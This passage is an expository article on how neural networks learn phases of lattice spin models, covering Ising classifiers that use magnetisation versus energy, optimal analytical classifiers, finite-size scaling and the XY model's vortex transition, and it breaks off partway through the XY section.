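# Why deep learning works on physical data, and what the networks learn

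## The gap between success and understanding

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Physicists train networks on physical data to sort snapshots of a magnet into phases, estimate the constants of a theory from simulated fields, draw new samples from a theory, represent the wave function of a quantum system, or predict the path of a planet. The results are often very accurate, but accuracy alone does not show what a network has learned from the data, or why the same few designs succeed on problems that have little in common.

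*Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning* (Blücher, Kades et al., 2020) says that a unified understanding of how and what these architectures learn "is still pending". As of 2026, that is still true of the field as a whole. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) finds "no unified scientific framework that explains why or how" networks perform as they do, though it argues that parts of a theory are emerging. For some networks, researchers have worked out much of what the network computes.

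The lack of formal justification for deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) was already an old complaint in 2020. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* that many advances of the previous two decades, especially in deep learning, had no such justification. They compared this with the Feynman path integral, which physicists rely on although nobody has defined it rigorously beyond one dimension.

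### Lattice data

Much of the evidence on what networks learn comes from simulations on a grid, or lattice. The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Every site i of a square grid carries a spin sᵢ, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). One complete assignment of spins to sites is a lattice configuration, and without an external magnetic field its energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites. With J = 1, each pair of equal spins lowers the energy by one unit and each pair of opposite spins raises it by one.

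In the Boltzmann distribution, the probability of a configuration with energy E at temperature T is proportional to e^(−E/T), in units that make Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. When T is low, the likely configurations have low energy, and nearly all their spins agree. When T is high, energy matters less, and disordered configurations dominate because there are so many more of them. Nobody can list every configuration, since even a 40 × 40 lattice has more than 10⁴⁸¹.

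Physicists therefore draw a sample by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to visit configurations in proportion to their probability. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Heightman and Płodzień, 2025) describes the usual method for the Ising model, the Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm starts from random spins and goes through the lattice site by site, computing the change in energy ΔE that flipping each spin would cause. It flips the spin if ΔE is zero or negative, and otherwise flips it with probability e^(−ΔE/T). Reversing a spin whose four neighbours all agree with it raises the energy by 8 units, so the algorithm accepts that flip about once in 200 attempts at T = 1.5 and about once in 14 at T = 3. After many sweeps, the configurations follow the Boltzmann distribution. The Ising data set of Mehta and colleagues consists of 10,000 such snapshots of a 40 ×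 40 lattice at a few fixed temperatures, and a network receives each snapshot as a list of 1,600 numbers.

The model has two phases. In the ordered phase, at low temperature, most spins point the same way; in the disordered phase they do not. The magnetisation, the average of all spins, separates the two. It is non-zero in the ordered phase and zero in the disordered one (physicists usually take its absolute value, because "mostly up" and "mostly down" are equally likely), and a quantity of this kind is called an order parameter. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly and located the phase transition at the critical temperature Tc = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269. Below it the magnetisation of a very large lattice is

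M = [1 − sinh(2/T)⁻⁴]^(1/8)

which gives about 0.99 at T = 1.5 and falls to zero at Tc. Few systems are this obliging. Finding the right order parameter is among the hardest steps in the study of a new model, as Heightman and Płodzień point out, and it is one reason why physicists hoped that networks could help.

Near the transition, large patches of the lattice fluctuate together. The correlation length, the typical distance over which spins influence one another, grows as |T − Tc|^(−ν), and just below Tc the magnetisation vanishes as (Tc − T)^β. For the two-dimensional Ising model, these critical exponents are ν = 1 and β = 1/8. Many other systems have exactly the same exponents because, close to a transition, long-distance behaviour depends only on the symmetry and the number of dimensions. Physicists call this universality. *Weight-Space Physics* (Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues, 2026) uses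 φ⁴ theory, a lattice field theory in the same universality class, as its example. Each site carries a real number φ instead of a spin. The probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−S), where S is a function called the action that replaces E/T. The adjustable numbers in S are the couplings. With two couplings, the theory has an ordered and a disordered phase, separated by a line of critical points in the plane of couplings.

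A true phase transition needs an infinite lattice. On a grid with L sites to a side, the correlation length cannot grow beyond L, and the transition spreads over a range of temperatures. Under finite-size scaling, measured quantities depend on temperature and size mainly through the combination (T − Tc)L^(1/ν), where Tc is the critical temperature, so with ν = 1, doubling L roughly halves the width of that range. This scaling lets physicists find Tc from finite lattices. The Binder cumulant, a ratio built from the fourth and second moments of the magnetisation, goes from 0 in the disordered phase to 2/3 in the ordered one, and the curves for different lattice sizes cross at Tc.

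### Networks and training

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b (the biases), and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to every entry of the result:

h(z) = σ(Wz + b)

A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The function must be non-linear because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. The intermediate lists of numbers are the network's activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the representation of that input.

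Training means choosing the weights and biases. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. For estimating a temperature, it may be the average squared error. For sorting into classes, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. In gradient descent, the computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and bias, moves them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

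Three designs recur in work on physical data:

- A fully connected network links every number in one layer to every neuron (unit) in the next, without any built-in notion of which sites are neighbours.
- A convolutional network slides the same small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole lattice, and so responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs.
- A transformer computes from the input itself how strongly each element should draw on every other element.

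An example from Heightman and Płodzień shows both the success and the puzzle. They trained a small convolutional network to label Ising configurations on a 50 × 50 lattice as ordered or disordered, using only temperatures below 1.5 and above 3. Then they ran it on the temperatures in between and looked for where it was least confident. This was at T = 2.26, within 0.01 of Onsager's value for the critical temperature. The agreement is closer than the lattice size warrants, since shifts of order 1/L, here 0.02, would be normal. But the training data included no example within 0.7 of the critical temperature, and nobody had given the network a formula for the magnetisation.

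The training task does not determine what the network learned. Magnetisation separates the two groups of training examples almost perfectly, since it is close to 1 in one group and close to 0 in the other. The energy per spin also separates them, since by the exact solution it is about −1.95 at T = 1.5 and −0.82 at T = 3. A network could reach nearly perfect accuracy with either quantity, a mixture of the two, or something that no physicist has named.

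### What "why does it work" asks

The question "why does it work?" combines three questions: whether a network of this size can express the required function, whether training finds weights that do so, and what the trained network represents internally. According to Simon and colleagues, machine learning theorists first studied what simple models could express and later studied when learning from a limited sample carries over to new cases, while internal representations became a pressing subject only with deep networks.

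Textbooks often explain the success of deep learning with the universal approximation theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). For any continuous function g on a bounded, closed domain and any error ε > 0, there is some number of hidden neurons N and some choice of weights for which the network stays within ε of g everywhere on the domain. Heightman and Płodzień call the result remarkable, and it does rule out one worry, that networks might be unable in principle to represent some order parameter.

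The theorem states only that a suitable network exists. It puts no limit on N, so it does not settle whether the network on a physicist's computer is large enough. For a 40 × 40 Ising lattice, a network with one hidden neuron for each possible configuration could reproduce any function, but it would need more than 10⁴⁸¹ neurons. The theorem cannot explain why networks with thousands or millions of weights suffice, because that depends on the functions that occur in physics, and the theorem covers all continuous functions alike. It also does not show how to find the weights or interpret the resulting activations.

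Training has to find weights that give low loss on the training examples and also predict well on new data. A look-up table of the training examples has zero loss on them but predicts nothing about other configurations. Classical learning theory could guarantee good predictions on new data for simple models with few parameters and well-behaved loss functions. Deep networks have many parameters and badly behaved loss functions, yet they do better than the classical results can guarantee or explain, as Simon and colleagues describe. Part of the reason must be the inductive bias of the network and its training together, which is the kind of function they tend towards when several fit the data. Gradient descent, for instance, often favours smooth functions. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*,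 stress that such a bias helps only if it suits the data, so it makes no sense to say that a network generalises without saying on which data. In the Ising classifier, for example, the loss did not fix the network's behaviour between T = 1.5 and T = 3, so the dip near Tc must come from its inductive bias and from the way spin patterns change with temperature.

Even when a network is expressive enough and trains well, what it represents remains an open question. Two networks can give the same answers on every test example but compute them from different quantities, and the difference may appear only when they are applied to a new lattice size or a new theory.

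### Reading a trained network

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, two terms that physicists often use interchangeably. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and describes how well a person can understand or approximate how it turns inputs into outputs. Explainability concerns the model's scientific content, and describes whether a person can connect that interpretation with existing knowledge of the physical system. Someone who finds that a neuron adds up all 1,600 inputs with equal weights has interpreted the neuron, and can explain it by recognising the sum as the magnetisation, up to a constant factor. On these definitions, an explainable model must be at least partly interpretable, but models are commonly interpretable without being explainable. This also happens in physics without machine learning. Astronomers describe the density of dark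 matter around galaxies with simple formulas whose parameters they understand well, but they cannot derive the shape of the curves from first principles.

Researchers use the term "interpretation" in different ways. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) use it for the whole process of translating what a model has learned into terms that people understand. They distinguish mechanistic interpretations, which follow the operations inside the model, from functional ones, which describe only the overall relation of input to output. They also distinguish local interpretations, which explain one prediction, from global ones, which explain what matters across all inputs.

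Gambhir and colleagues start from a more contentious axiom, that learned models are "no different than classical models, except in size". Newton's law of gravity and a neural network are both functions with parameters fitted to measurements, and a physicist can ask where each holds, how it fails and what its parameters mean. This is a good corrective to the idea that networks are inherently mysterious. Every weight and activation can be measured, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to their complexity.

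But the difference in size matters a great deal. Newton's law of gravity has one constant, and the formula makes clear that it sets the strength of gravity. A fully connected network that takes in a 40 × 40 lattice and has 100 neurons in its first hidden layer has 160,000 weights in that layer alone. Individual weights also have no fixed meaning. Renumbering the hidden neurons changes the list of weights but not the function, and this is one of several such redundancies that Göbel and colleagues had to remove before they could compare networks. So the axiom points to the right questions, but it offers little help in answering them for a large network.

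Researchers use three main families of methods to understand trained networks. One is attribution, which scores how much each input or internal part contributed to an output. Blücher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution method. Some take the derivative of the output with respect to each input, some pass the output's score backwards through the layers and divide it up, and some cover part of the input and observe how the output changes. Derivatives measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, which is not the same as what caused the output.

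A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as energy, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but Gambhir and colleagues warn that the network may not use it. A probe may also fail only because it was trained badly. In a causal intervention, the researcher changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. This tests whether the network uses the information as well as whether the information is present.

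### Where the right answer is known

When researchers apply any of these methods to photographs or text, a plausible interpretation is hard to refute because nobody knows independently what a good representation should contain. Göbel and colleagues therefore propose lattice theory as a test bed. The formula for the probability of every configuration is known up to an overall constant, and a few couplings control the whole system. The theory of phase transitions predicts exponents and scaling laws that a network's internals must match if they capture the physics, and these numerical predictions can turn out wrong. Researchers can also generate as much data as the computer allows, at any temperature and lattice size.

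Knowing the answer also creates a risk that researchers will find what they expect. Gambhir and colleagues observe that if an attribution method shows that a network relies on the expected quantity, the result confirms only that the model is consistent with prior expectations. They advise researchers to decide beforehand what they would do with each possible result, much as experimenters keep their analysis blind. The risk applies to lattice systems because their physical quantities change together. As an Ising magnet warms up, its magnetisation falls and its energy rises, so an output that follows one will also correlate with the other. Only a test that separates the two can show which one a network computes.

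## The Ising magnet: a network that can be understood completely

Physicists have shown that one family of small networks classifies Ising configurations by their magnetisation rather than their energy. They can write down the networks' weights, derive the values they take after training, and explain why a network trained on one lattice also works on another. They have also derived the best possible classifier for the same kind of task, which uses the energy.

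### A classifier for raw spins

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a fully connected network on the raw spins of an L × L square lattice. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each with a sigmoid activation (a smooth step from 0 to 1), and two output neurons, one for low temperature and one for high. The configurations came from Monte Carlo simulations over a broad range of temperatures on both sides of the transition, and each was labelled by whether its temperature was below or above the known critical value. The loss was the cross-entropy plus L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

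The network correctly labelled 94% of new configurations from the same temperatures for a 10 × 10 lattice, and up to 99% for a 40 × 40 one. This improvement fits finite-size scaling, since most mistakes occur in a range of temperatures around Tc that narrows as L grows.

High accuracy on the square lattice is not very surprising, since the labels already contained the critical temperature. A more interesting test used a triangular lattice, where every spin has six neighbours instead of four and the transition lies at Tc = 4/ln 3 ≈ 3.640957. Carrasquilla and Melko fed 30 × 30 triangular configurations to the network trained on square lattices, without retraining it, and looked for the temperature at which its two average outputs were equal. They found 3.63581, about 0.14% below the exact value. The training labels had not contained the triangular lattice's critical temperature, and the input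 did not indicate which sites were neighbours.

This transfer is also indirect evidence about what the network computes. The magnetisation is the same sum on every lattice, but the energy depends on which sites are neighbours, and its value at the transition differs between lattices. In the exact solutions, the average product of neighbouring spins at Tc is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 on the square lattice and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 on the triangular one. A network that separated the phases at the square-lattice energy would therefore place the triangular transition at too low a temperature, even on a very large lattice.

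### Three neurons built by hand

To see whether the magnetisation alone could do the job, Carrasquilla and Melko built a toy network by hand. Its hidden layer has three neurons, and each outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Every neuron gives all sites the same weight, so its input depends only on the magnetisation m. Apart from a common positive factor, the three inputs are

m − ε,  −m − ε,  m + ε

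where ε, a number between 0 and 1, is the only free parameter. The neurons therefore respond to "up", "down" and "not down". The low-temperature output adds their signals with weights 2, 1 and −1, the high-temperature output adds them with weights −2, −2 and 1, and whichever output has a positive total switches on.

| Configuration | "Up" neuron | "Down" neuron | "Not down" neuron | Low-temperature total | High-temperature total |
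|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly up (m > ε) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mostly down (m < −ε) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Mixed (m between −ε and ε) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The network simply answers "low temperature" when |m| exceeds ε. On the triangular lattice, this rule put the transition at 3.63403, nearly as close to the true value as the trained network's estimate. Carrasquilla and Melko emphasise that the toy network contains no information about the critical temperature. It can still locate the transition because the magnetisation rises so steeply just below Tc that many different thresholds give nearly the same answer. By Onsager's formula, the magnetisation of an infinite square lattice is already 0.5 at T = 2.267, less than 0.1% below the transition.

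A hand-built network shows only that the magnetisation m is enough to distinguish the phases. A network with three sigmoid neurons was also trained on 30 × 30 lattices, starting from random weights, to check what training produces. After training, the input to each hidden neuron was approximately a linear function of m. This suggests that the weights into each first-layer neuron were nearly equal, because the input is a weighted sum of spins and can follow m across all configurations only if they are.

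The design of the network also makes this outcome more likely. The energy is a sum of products of spins, which no single first-layer neuron can compute. The obvious way to compute it in a fully connected network uses two hidden neurons for every neighbouring pair, or 3,600 neurons on a 30 × 30 lattice, while a weighted sum needs only one. The same 100-neuron design also worked for a magnet in which opposite neighbouring spins lower the energy, where a sum with alternating signs reveals the order. It did no better than guessing on an Ising gauge theory, which has no order parameter of this kind.

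### Two neurons and one exponent

Kim and Kim (2018), in *Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality*, first examined the weights of a trained network with 50 hidden neurons. Some neurons gave every site nearly the same positive weight, others gave every site nearly the same negative weight, and the rest had weights close to zero. The 50 neurons were in effect equivalent to two, one receiving m and the other −m.

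They therefore built a network with only two hidden neurons. With N sites, the first-layer weights are 1/N for one neuron and −1/N for the other, and both have the bias −μ. The output layer gives both neurons the weight 4Λ and has the bias −2Λ. The output for a configuration with magnetisation m is then

q = f(4Λ[f(m − μ) + f(−m − μ)] − 2Λ), with f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and q near 1 means "ordered". The network needs both neurons because a magnet that points mostly up and one that points mostly down must get the same answer. Training adjusts only μ, which sets the threshold, and Λ, which sets how sharply the output switches.

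Expanding the formula for small m makes its behaviour easier to see:

q ≈ f((3Λ/8)(m² − m*²)), with μ ≈ ln 3 + m*²/4

Here m* is the magnetisation at which the output equals 1/2. A good classifier has this threshold at a magnetisation typical of the transition. On a lattice of side L, this value falls as L^(−β/ν) by finite-size scaling, which is L^(−1/8) for the two-dimensional Ising model. So m*² falls as L^(−1/4), and μ − ln 3 must fall at the same rate. The differences in m² that the network must resolve also shrink as L^(−1/4), so Λ must grow as L^(1/4).

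Kim and Kim derived both laws by minimising the cross-entropy, then checked them numerically. For lattices up to 48 × 48, they estimated how many configurations have each combination of energy and magnetisation, which took about four months on one processor for the largest lattice. These counts let them compute the loss at any temperature and minimise it directly. As L increased, the trained parameters approached the predicted powers, for square and triangular lattices and for two different ranges of training temperature. Convergence is slow because the exponent 1/8 is so small that the factor L^(−1/8) is still 0.42 at L = 1,000.

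Extrapolating the two-neuron network's results to an infinite lattice gave a critical temperature of 2.267(1), where the digit in brackets is the uncertainty in the last place. The 100-neuron network gave 2.266(2), so the estimate was no less accurate with 98 fewer neurons. When Kim and Kim used the predicted powers to extend the trained parameters to larger lattices, the estimate rose to about 2.269, which matches the exact value.

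### Why the network transfers

The scaling of μ and Λ also explains the triangular result. Kim and Kim (2020), in *Emergence of a finite-size-scaling function in the supervised learning*, give the argument in its clearest form:

1. In the trained network, the output depends on m and L only through the combination |m|L^(1/8).
2. Close to the transition of the lattice under test, the probability of finding a given magnetisation depends on |m|L^(1/8) and on (T − Tc)L^(1/ν), where Tc belongs to that lattice.
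3. Averaging the output over test configurations removes m and leaves a function of (T − Tc)L^(1/ν) alone.
4. At T = Tc this combination is zero for every L, so the curves for different lattice sizes all cross there.

The argument uses only one property of the training lattice, the ratio β/ν = 1/8. The triangular lattice has the same exponents by universality, so a network trained on square lattices also finds the triangular lattice's transition. With parameters from small square lattices, the two-neuron network gave a transition temperature of about 3.637.

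The argument also implies that a network trained in two dimensions should not work on a cubic lattice, because β/ν differs in three dimensions, where it is about 0.518. Kim and Kim tested this in their 2018 paper. The curves for different sizes no longer met at a single point, and extrapolation gave a critical temperature of 4.4695. When they put the three-dimensional exponent in by hand, the curves crossed and the estimate became 4.51152, in agreement with independent simulations. The original network's estimate was off by only 1%, so someone who looked at the temperature alone could easily have taken it for a success.

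The 2018 derivation replaced the magnetisation at each temperature by its average, although the fluctuations are large near Tc. Two years later, Kim and Kim themselves called this "a crude assumption". Their newer model includes the fluctuations and has a single parameter, a threshold ε on |m|. Minimising the cross-entropy sets ε to the value of |m| that occurs equally often above and below Tc in the training data. Because the distribution of m depends on L through |m|L^(1/8), this condition can hold at every size only if ε shrinks as L^(−1/8). Numerical training on square lattices gave the same exponent.

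Kim and Kim also plotted the output of a 50-neuron network, trained on raw spins, against |m|L^(1/8), and the results for all lattice sizes fell on one curve. This result matters more than the neat one-parameter model, because nobody had built the magnetisation into the larger network. In a last test, they fixed the threshold using Landau's mean-field theory, a standard approximate formula for magnets, and applied it to Ising spins on random graphs that share the mean-field exponents. The estimate was 3.6595(5), against an exact value of about 3.6599.

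### Equal accuracy, different weights

Kim and Kim fixed the first-layer weights of the two-neuron network, so it received the magnetisation and had no need to learn it. Wetzel and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write in their review that inspecting this network verifies that it learns the magnetisation. The evidence about learning comes from the larger networks, where it depends on the strength of the L2 penalty.

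The 50-neuron network trained on 412,200 configurations for each lattice size, with penalty strengths λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001. At every strength, it answered correctly on about 95% of held-out configurations, but its weights and its behaviour on triangular lattices varied with λ.

| Penalty strength λ | Held-out accuracy | First-layer weights | Estimate of Tc on square and triangular lattices |
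|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 95% | One sign throughout each active neuron | Consistent |
| 0.001 | about 95% | Plus, minus and zero groups, with defects | Strongly dependent on lattice size |
| 0.0005 and below | about 95% | Mixed signs within a neuron | Poor on triangular lattices, and worse as λ falls |

Accuracy was slightly higher for λ between 0.0005 and 0.01, a range that includes networks whose readable structure had already faded. A physicist who tuned λ for accuracy could therefore have chosen a network that transfers badly, and its test accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

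To see why a strong penalty makes the weights readable, suppose a neuron's weights must add up to a fixed total, so that it responds to m with a given strength. The sum of their squares is then smallest when all the weights are equal, so any pattern added to equal weights increases the penalty without improving the response to m. Under a weak penalty such patterns remain, and they can fit peculiarities of the training data. Kim and Kim suspect that their weakly penalised networks overfitted the sharp step in the square-lattice labels.

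So networks that the penalty has pushed towards a simple form can be understood completely. The weakly penalised networks classify equally well, but nobody has explained as fully what they compute.

### The best possible classifier

In *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, Arnold and Schäfer (2022) worked out, without examining a trained network, what any network would output if it had enough capacity and training reached the lowest possible loss.

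Call the low-temperature part of the training data region I, with label 1, and the high-temperature part region II, with label 0. Suppose a particular configuration x occurs M_I times in region I and M_II times in region II, and the classifier's output for it is y. Apart from a constant factor, x contributes

−M_I ln y − M_II ln(1 − y)

to the cross-entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives M_I/y = M_II/(1 − y), and therefore y = M_I/(M_I + M_II). With enough data, the counts are proportional to the probabilities of drawing x in each region, so

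y(x) = P_I(x)/(P_I(x) + P_II(x))

No classifier can do better on average. The formula depends only on the probability of each configuration in the two regions, and does not refer to patterns, order, or how similar two configurations are.

For a magnet in equilibrium these are the Boltzmann probabilities e^(−E/T)/Z(T), where Z(T) makes them add up to 1. Two configurations with the same energy are equally probable at every temperature, so they must get the same y. The optimal classifier therefore depends on a configuration only through its energy. If each region consists of a single temperature, the formula becomes

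y = 1/(1 + (Z_I/Z_II) e^(E(1/T_I − 1/T_II)))

which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the energy rises. The magnetisation appears nowhere.

### A lattice small enough to list

A 2 × 2 lattice is small enough to check all this by hand. With periodic boundaries, opposite edges are neighbours, so each site is paired twice with each of its two neighbours, giving eight pairs. There are 16 configurations. Let J = 1 and the two training temperatures be 1 and 4, one on each side of the infinite lattice's critical temperature.

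| Configuration | Number | Energy | Size of m | Probability of each at T = 1 | Probability of each at T = 4 | Optimal y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spins equal | 2 | −8 | 1 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.65 |
| One spin differs | 8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.00017 | 0.037 | 0.0045 |
| Two opposed rows or columns | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.00017 | 0.037 | 0.0045 |
| Checkerboard | 2 | +8 | 0 | 0.00000006 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

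The optimal classifier assigns the same probability to all twelve zero-energy configurations. A classifier based on magnetisation separates them, because eight have |m| = 1/2 and four have m = 0. It also gives those four the same output as the checkerboards, although the optimal probabilities of the two groups differ by a factor of 400. The best classifier that uses only |m| outputs 0.65 for |m| = 1, 0.0045 for |m| = 1/2 and 0.0042 for m = 0.

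The two functions differ, but the training task barely distinguishes them. If "low temperature" means y > 1/2, they agree on the label of every configuration, so both have an accuracy of about 73%. Their cross-entropies are 0.50815 and 0.50817. With a realistic number of samples, statistical noise would be much larger than this difference, so the network's design and the details of its training would determine which function it learned.

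### Why the best classifier can miss the transition

Arnold and Schäfer found that the optimal classifier can fail badly at finding Tc. For a 60 × 60 lattice, they used training data from only the two ends of the temperature range, T = 0.05 and T = 10. At T = 0.05 practically every configuration is a ground state, with all spins equal, so a single reversed spin is enough for the classifier to label a configuration as high-temperature.

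The average output at an intermediate temperature therefore tracks the probability of drawing a perfect ground state. At T = 1.5, deep in the ordered phase, a typical 60 × 60 configuration has about 24 spins that point against the majority, and the optimal classifier classifies it as high-temperature. As the lattice grows, the temperature at which the average output changes fastest drifts towards zero instead of settling at 2.269.

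Arnold and Schäfer report that small networks, strongly regularised networks and networks stopped early in training do locate the transition. They conclude that these networks succeed because they underfit, meaning they are too restricted to solve the task defined by the loss function. They see a mismatch between that task and the goal of finding a phase transition. With learning by confusion, however, a related method that tries different temperatures as the boundary between labels, even the optimal classifier finds the Ising transition.

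This account of the 2016 experiment needs two qualifications. First, Carrasquilla and Melko trained on a broad range of temperatures, with labels that changed at Tc. The optimal classifier for such labels has its boundary at the energies typical of Tc, so it too would find the square-lattice transition. Underfitting is therefore not needed to explain their network's success there. Second, Arnold and Schäfer confirmed their formulas for the Ising model with networks that received the energy of each configuration, not the spins, so those networks could not have used the magnetisation. The experiments show that large networks approach the optimum when given the energy, but not whether they would do so from raw spins.

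The triangular lattice shows the difference between the optimal classifier and the actual network more clearly. Given a triangular configuration, the optimal square-lattice classifier would still add up the square-lattice energy, which has the wrong value at the triangular transition. The 100-neuron network located the triangular transition temperature to within 0.14%. Arnold and Schäfer leave open whether their theory can explain this kind of transfer. Kim and Kim do explain it, but their explanation relies on the network using the magnetisation, which the optimal classifier does not use.

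The best answer to the task, P_I/(P_I + P_II), follows from the data and the loss function, so it would be the same for every network. It therefore does not show which approximation to it a given network has learned.

### What tips a network towards the energy

Later work has found both quantities. Wetzel and colleagues list Ising classifiers in which researchers identified the magnetisation, the energy, or domain walls (the boundaries between regions of up and down spins). In one of these studies, Wetzel and Scherzer reduced a network's capacity until its performance dropped, then extracted formulas for the magnetisation and the energy from the reduced network. In another, Suchsland and Wessel examined the weights of fully connected and convolutional networks and found the magnetisation and domain walls.

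According to the review, Arnold and co-workers proved that the energy is sufficient for learning the Ising phases, provided that the model has reached the minimum of its loss. "Sufficient" is best read here in its statistical sense, meaning that once the energy is known, the rest of the configuration adds no information about the temperature. A classifier therefore needs only the energy, though it may still use other features of the configuration.

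Wetzel and colleagues also cite a more general result from the same group, that several of these methods detect transitions using signals that approximate the Fisher information. This quantity measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a change in temperature. For a magnet in equilibrium, it equals the heat capacity divided by T², which helps explain why such methods can find a transition without any order parameter. The approximation can evidently be poor, since in the 60 × 60 example the heat capacity peaked near Tc while the classifier's signal drifted away from it.

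Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, set out to make a network learn the energy. They trained a convolutional network on 300 snapshots of a 16 × 16 lattice, deliberately including snapshots from the ordered phase with unusually low magnetisation. A simulation that flips one spin at a time can get stuck in such states, for instance with one large region up and another down. Classifying these snapshots by magnetisation puts them in the wrong phase, but classifying them by energy does not, because most neighbouring spins still point the same way. Convolution also helps the network learn the energy, since a small filter can detect where neighbours differ.

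Manning-Coe and colleagues compared the inputs to the network's neurons with the energy, the magnetisation and the absolute magnetisation. Every neuron in the final layer was perfectly correlated or anti-correlated with the energy. This held for both ordinary training and grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later predicts new ones correctly. They had induced grokking by scaling up the initial weights, so a very different course of training led to the same quantity. But they changed the data and the architecture together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The evidence is also correlational, since they did not alter activations to see whether the output changed.

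The quantity a network learns can also change during training. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained networks without labels. An autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, so it has to learn a compact description of the data. They trained many autoencoders on 300,000 configurations of a 16 × 16 lattice at five temperatures between 2.1 and 2.4, and tracked the reconstruction error at several spatial scales. The networks learned the magnetisation first, as a global average, and the energy later, as they gradually resolved smaller scales. The depth and width of the network and the learning rate controlled these stages, and deep networks trained at moderate or high learning rates stalled before reaching either stage.

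## The XY model: a network that takes the easier feature

In the Ising magnet, the magnetisation was both the order parameter and the easiest quantity for small networks to use. In the two-dimensional XY model, the phase transition comes instead from small whirls in the pattern of spins, but a finite lattice also has a magnetisation, which varies with temperature and is much easier to compute.

### A transition made by vortices

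Each site of the XY model carries an arrow that can point in any direction in the plane, given by an angle θᵢ. The energy is

E = −J Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs, so parallel arrows have the lowest energy. All temperatures below take J = 1.

Because the arrows can turn by arbitrarily small amounts, gradual rotations across the lattice, called spin waves, take very little energy. In two dimensions they destroy the magnetisation of an infinite lattice at every temperature above zero (the Mermin-Wagner theorem). At low temperature a weaker kind of order remains, in which the correlation between two arrows falls as a power of the distance between them. At high temperature the correlation falls exponentially. Spin waves alone cannot cause this change. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that without vortices the power law would hold at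 all temperatures.

A vortex is a point around which the arrows make one full turn. To find one on a lattice, we go round a square of four neighbouring sites and take the four differences between successive angles. These always sum to zero, so we first shift each difference into the range from −π to π by adding or subtracting 2π where necessary. The total is then usually zero, but it is 2π for a vortex and −2π for an antivortex, around which the arrows turn the other way. For example, arrows at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° give three differences of 90° and one of −270°, which shifts to 90°, so the total is 360°, or 2π.

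Kosterlitz and Thouless explained the transition by weighing energy against entropy. On an L × L lattice an isolated vortex has an energy of about π ln L, and it can sit in about L² places, which gives it an entropy of 2 ln L. Its free energy, the energy minus temperature times entropy, is therefore about

(π − 2T) ln L

At low temperature this free energy is positive and grows with L, so isolated vortices do not occur on large lattices. A vortex and an antivortex can still form a tight pair, because their distortions cancel at a distance. Once the free energy becomes negative, the pairs separate and free vortices destroy the remaining order. The crude formula gives a transition temperature of T = π/2 ≈ 1.57, which is too high because spin waves and bound pairs have already softened the lattice. Replacing J with the helicity modulus Υ, the lattice's actual resistance to a twist, gives the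 condition Υ = 2T/π, which physicists use to find the transition in simulations. The accepted temperature is T_KT = 0.8929(1), the value given in *Reconstruction of spin structures from topological charge distributions* (2026).

Ordinary thermodynamic measurements are poor guides to this transition. The heat capacity is smooth at T_KT and peaks above it, between about 1.0 and 1.1, where most vortex pairs unbind. Finite-size effects also fade very slowly as the lattice size L grows. The apparent transition temperature exceeds T_KT by an amount proportional to 1/(ln L)², so going from L = 8 to L = 64 reduces the excess only by a factor of four. The magnetisation at T_KT falls as L^(−1/8), so it drops by only 23% over the same range. On any lattice a network is likely to be given, the XY model therefore looks magnetised at low temperature.

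### Accurate, but without the expected drift

Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, asked whether a network given only raw angles and phase labels would learn to compute vortices. They simulated lattices from L = 8 to L = 64 in steps of 8, at 64 temperatures between 0.1 and 3.0, with 1,000 training configurations per temperature. They labeled each configuration by whether its temperature was below or above the infinite-lattice value of T_KT, regardless of lattice size.

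A fully connected network with 1,024 hidden neurons classified the larger lattices badly. A convolutional network with two layers of small filters did well, and its accuracy rose with L, although at L = 64 it had only about a ninth as many parameters as the fully connected network. Beach and colleagues then measured the temperature at which the convolutional network's output crossed 0.5. This temperature follows finite-size scaling in the Ising model, but it showed no clear trend with L in the XY model.

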